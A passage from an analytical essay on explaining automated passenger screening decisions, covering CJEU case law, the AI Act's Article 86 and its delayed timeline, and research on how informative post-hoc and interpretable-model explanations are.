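The criteria must also take account of facts in the passenger's favour, such as the young children in the invented rule. The criteria must not use race, religion, health or several other characteristics, and even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The unit must keep records of both the automated processing and the human review.

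The CJEU gave different people different rights to information:

| Who | What they must be able to do | What the authorities may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Use objective review criteria to check whether the match is sound and free of discrimination | – |
| Passenger, before any court case | Understand how the criteria and the program work, well enough to decide whether to sue | The criteria themselves |
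| Passenger, during a court case | Examine the grounds and evidence, including the criteria | This material, if there is a threat to State security |
| Judge | Examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them | Nothing |

The demand for reasons is hardest to meet before a passenger brings a court case, because the Court didn't explain how someone can understand how the criteria work without knowing what they are. A unit could describe the kinds of data it uses, how it sets and reviews the criteria, and what the human reviewer does. That would help a passenger understand the system, but the description would be the same for everyone and would not show why the program had picked out this passenger.

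### What counts as a meaningful explanation

In a dispute over a phone contract, the Court said more about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

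Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

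In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the CJEU required the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer couldn't be expected to understand either. The company still had to explain the system, however complex it was.

"Actually applied" amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and "intelligible" also requires the explanation to suit its reader. The Court also held that the company had to explain any difference between the score sent to the customer and the one behind the refusal.

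The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, one that tells the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU left that decision to the national court and did not approve counterfactuals in general. The requirement to describe what the system did still applies.

Companies can't refuse an explanation simply by calling the method a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

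The ruling applies to passenger screening only by analogy. The GDPR doesn't cover authorities that process data to prevent or detect crime, and the right to an explanation in this case concerned fully automated decisions. Passenger screening is governed by its own directive and includes human review. But both judgments let the court see protected information that may be withheld from the person affected.

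### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems used in law enforcement and migration.

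The right has gaps that matter for security work. EU or national law can create exceptions to it, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 2 of the Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service using software only for national security would therefore be exempt, but a police unit using the same software to look for drug smugglers would not be exempt on that ground.

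The Act's recitals also say that it should not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A passenger information unit that avoids machine learning to comply with the 2022 judgment may therefore fall outside Article 86, and the passengers it screens would have to rely on the judgment and the PNR directive.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the list of high-risk systems that covers law enforcement and migration.

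The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only certain sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A traveller who invoked Article 86 today might be told that no such system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

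### What one explanation can reveal about a model

A SHAP chart or a counterfactual may not be enough for an authority to meet these demands. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that explanations of individual outputs often reveal very little about the model that produced them.

Their setting is a model $f$ that takes a row of numbers and returns a score. The recipient knows only that $f$ belongs to some set of possible functions $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees. The recipient then learns the score for one input $x_0$, and afterwards an explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Each piece of information eliminates some possibilities:

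$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

Eliminating a few functions is not enough for an explanation to count as informative. The functions that remain must also be less complex as a set, which Günther and colleagues measure with Rademacher complexity. In its usual form, this is

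$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a coin toss. The formula measures how well the best function in the set can match random labels. A set of straight lines matches them poorly, whereas a set containing every possible curve can match almost anything. An explanation is informative if $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$.

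An invented example shows why a true explanation can fail this test. A program flags a passenger who booked one day before departure. The unit explains that a booking made ten days ahead, with everything else the same, would not have raised a flag. At least two very different programs fit that explanation:

| Days booked ahead | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag |
| 10 | No flag | No flag |
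| 11 | No flag | Flag |
| 30 | No flag | Flag |

The passenger would probably conclude that early bookings are safe, which is true for program A but not for program B. The explanation rules out any program that flags the ten-day booking, but the remaining programs could still treat other bookings in almost any way.

A complex model with hundreds of inputs can behave erratically in places that nobody has checked, even though few people would write a rule that looks as absurd as Program B. The passenger cannot know whether this model does. Günther and colleagues show which assumptions matter for four kinds of explanation. One of them, the anchor, is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output.

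| Explanation | Not informative if the recipient knows only that | Informative if the recipient also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The function is differentiable | Its slopes and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | The function is differentiable | Its score can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | The model is a decision tree | The tree is shallow |
| Anchor | The model is a decision tree | The tree is shallow |

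In the example, the unit could tell the passenger that the program flags scores of 0.5 or more, that the ten-day booking would score 0.4, and that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per day. For a booking made $t$ days ahead, the score is then at most

$$0.4+0.02\,|t-10|$$

which is below 0.5 for any booking made between 6 and 14 days ahead. The passenger now has a definite fact about nine different booking dates, and program B is no longer possible because it flags bookings made 11 days ahead.

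The other remedy is to add information to the explanation. The unit could guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, meaning that it holds for the passenger's record and every record close to it. The passenger would then learn how the program treats similar travellers. Under either remedy, someone else has to check the guarantee, since a passenger can't verify a limit on the score's rate of change from a single letter.

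Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of individual outputs would be appropriate under Article 86. That may go too far, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of one decision, not knowledge of the whole function. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the program would not have flagged a passenger if their nationality alone had been different. This would hardly narrow down the possible programs, so it would not be informative in the theorem's sense. It could still be the most important fact in the case, as strong evidence that the program treated the passenger differently because of nationality.

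The theorem weakens general conclusions drawn from individual explanations much more. A judge who saw one harmless counterfactual could not infer that nationality never affects the program's output. To conclude that, the judge would need a simple model, a guarantee about its behaviour, or tests on many records.

### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on developers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) recounts her argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would be equivalent to it, and people could discard the original. She also objected that saliency maps show only which parts of an input a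 network uses, not how it uses them.

Rudin argued that simple models often perform about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured features. She rejected the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, which DARPA had assumed when it drew its "notional" graph of accuracy against explainability. Her claim is most plausible for data like passenger records, which consist largely of named fields such as payment method and booking date. The claim would still need testing on real records, which the authorities hold.

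Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that claim to describe the whole model. An account of one decision can be true without reproducing the model. The ten-day counterfactual is true of both programs in the example, and the minimal explanations that VoTE-XAI produced for network alerts came with a logical guarantee. But Günther and colleagues' result supports her recommendation in another way, because even a true account of one decision may reveal almost nothing about the others.

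A short list of written rules has clear advantages for passenger screening. The criteria are fixed in advance, as the directive requires. A reviewer can see exactly which conditions a passenger met without using LIME or SHAP, and a judge can read the rule that the program applied. Anyone allowed to read the rule can also see whether it mentions nationality.

Reading a rule doesn't reveal every kind of discrimination, though. The invented rule about cash payments doesn't mention ethnic origin, but it would put an ethnic group at a disadvantage if its members paid in cash more often than other passengers. Detecting this requires statistics on whom the rule flags. The PNR directive forbids units to process passenger data that reveal ethnic origin, so they may struggle to produce these statistics.

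### The case for post-hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine even though they only approximate the model. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people still rely on them. In one experiment they cite, teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

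The radiology result is better evidence that explanations can help professionals make decisions than anything in the fraud trials. But a radiologist can look at the highlighted part of the X-ray and judge whether it shows a lesion. A reviewer who learns that a booking date contributed 0.2 to a score already knows the date, and can't tell from it why the person is travelling. The result would apply best to passenger screening if the explanation directed reviewers to something they could check, such as a name on the booking that also appears in an investigation.

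Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who built the system, how reliable it is, and where it is known to fail. Passenger information units could publish some of this without revealing their criteria. For instance, they could report how many matches came from databases, how many came from the criteria, and what share of each the reviewers rejected. A passenger deciding whether to sue might learn more from those figures than from a chart of feature credits.

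Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a different case, based on how scientists work. Scientists learn from simplified models they know are partly false, and an approximate explanation can similarly suggest a hypothesis about the world for researchers to test. On this view, an explanation need not perfectly match the model it describes, and its value depends on how well the hypothesis survives testing.

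This suits developing criteria better than judging passengers. If a SHAP analysis led investigators to suspect that traffickers often book through a particular travel agency, they could check the idea against closed cases before writing a rule. A passenger at the border needs reasons for a decision already made, and an untested hypothesis is a poor reason to detain anyone. Oh's defence also covers only models that researchers can access freely. The unit's own staff may have that access, and a court can demand it, but the passenger has neither the model nor the data needed to test the explanation.

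### Reasons that must stay secret

The need for secrecy weakens the case for interpretable models in one respect. When a model's rule is the explanation, explaining a decision fully to passengers also reveals the rule to smugglers. A smuggler who knew the invented criterion could avoid meeting it by paying by card or booking four days ahead.

Post-hoc explanations don't avoid this problem. Counterfactuals would help smugglers as they would help the data thief in the network example, especially if smugglers compared theirs. Under Günther and colleagues' measure, an explanation is informative to the extent that it narrows down what the model could be. That also makes it useful to someone trying to evade the system. In the booking example, the guarantee about the score made the passenger's explanation informative, but it also identified nine booking dates that would have avoided the flag.

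The conflict is only partial, because passengers and smugglers don't need all the same facts. The unit could tell a passenger who suspects discrimination whether nationality made a difference without revealing the thresholds a smuggler wants to know, such as how many days ahead to book.

The two judgments suggest a way to give the passenger a reliable answer. The unit would give the criteria and the program to a judge, who could ask an independent expert to rerun the passenger's record with only the nationality changed. To look for a wider pattern, the expert could do the same with several thousand other records. The judge could then tell the passenger what the tests had found while keeping the thresholds secret. This would work for a black box as well as for a list of rules, but with rules the judge could also read the criterion and decide whether it was a reasonable ground for suspicion.
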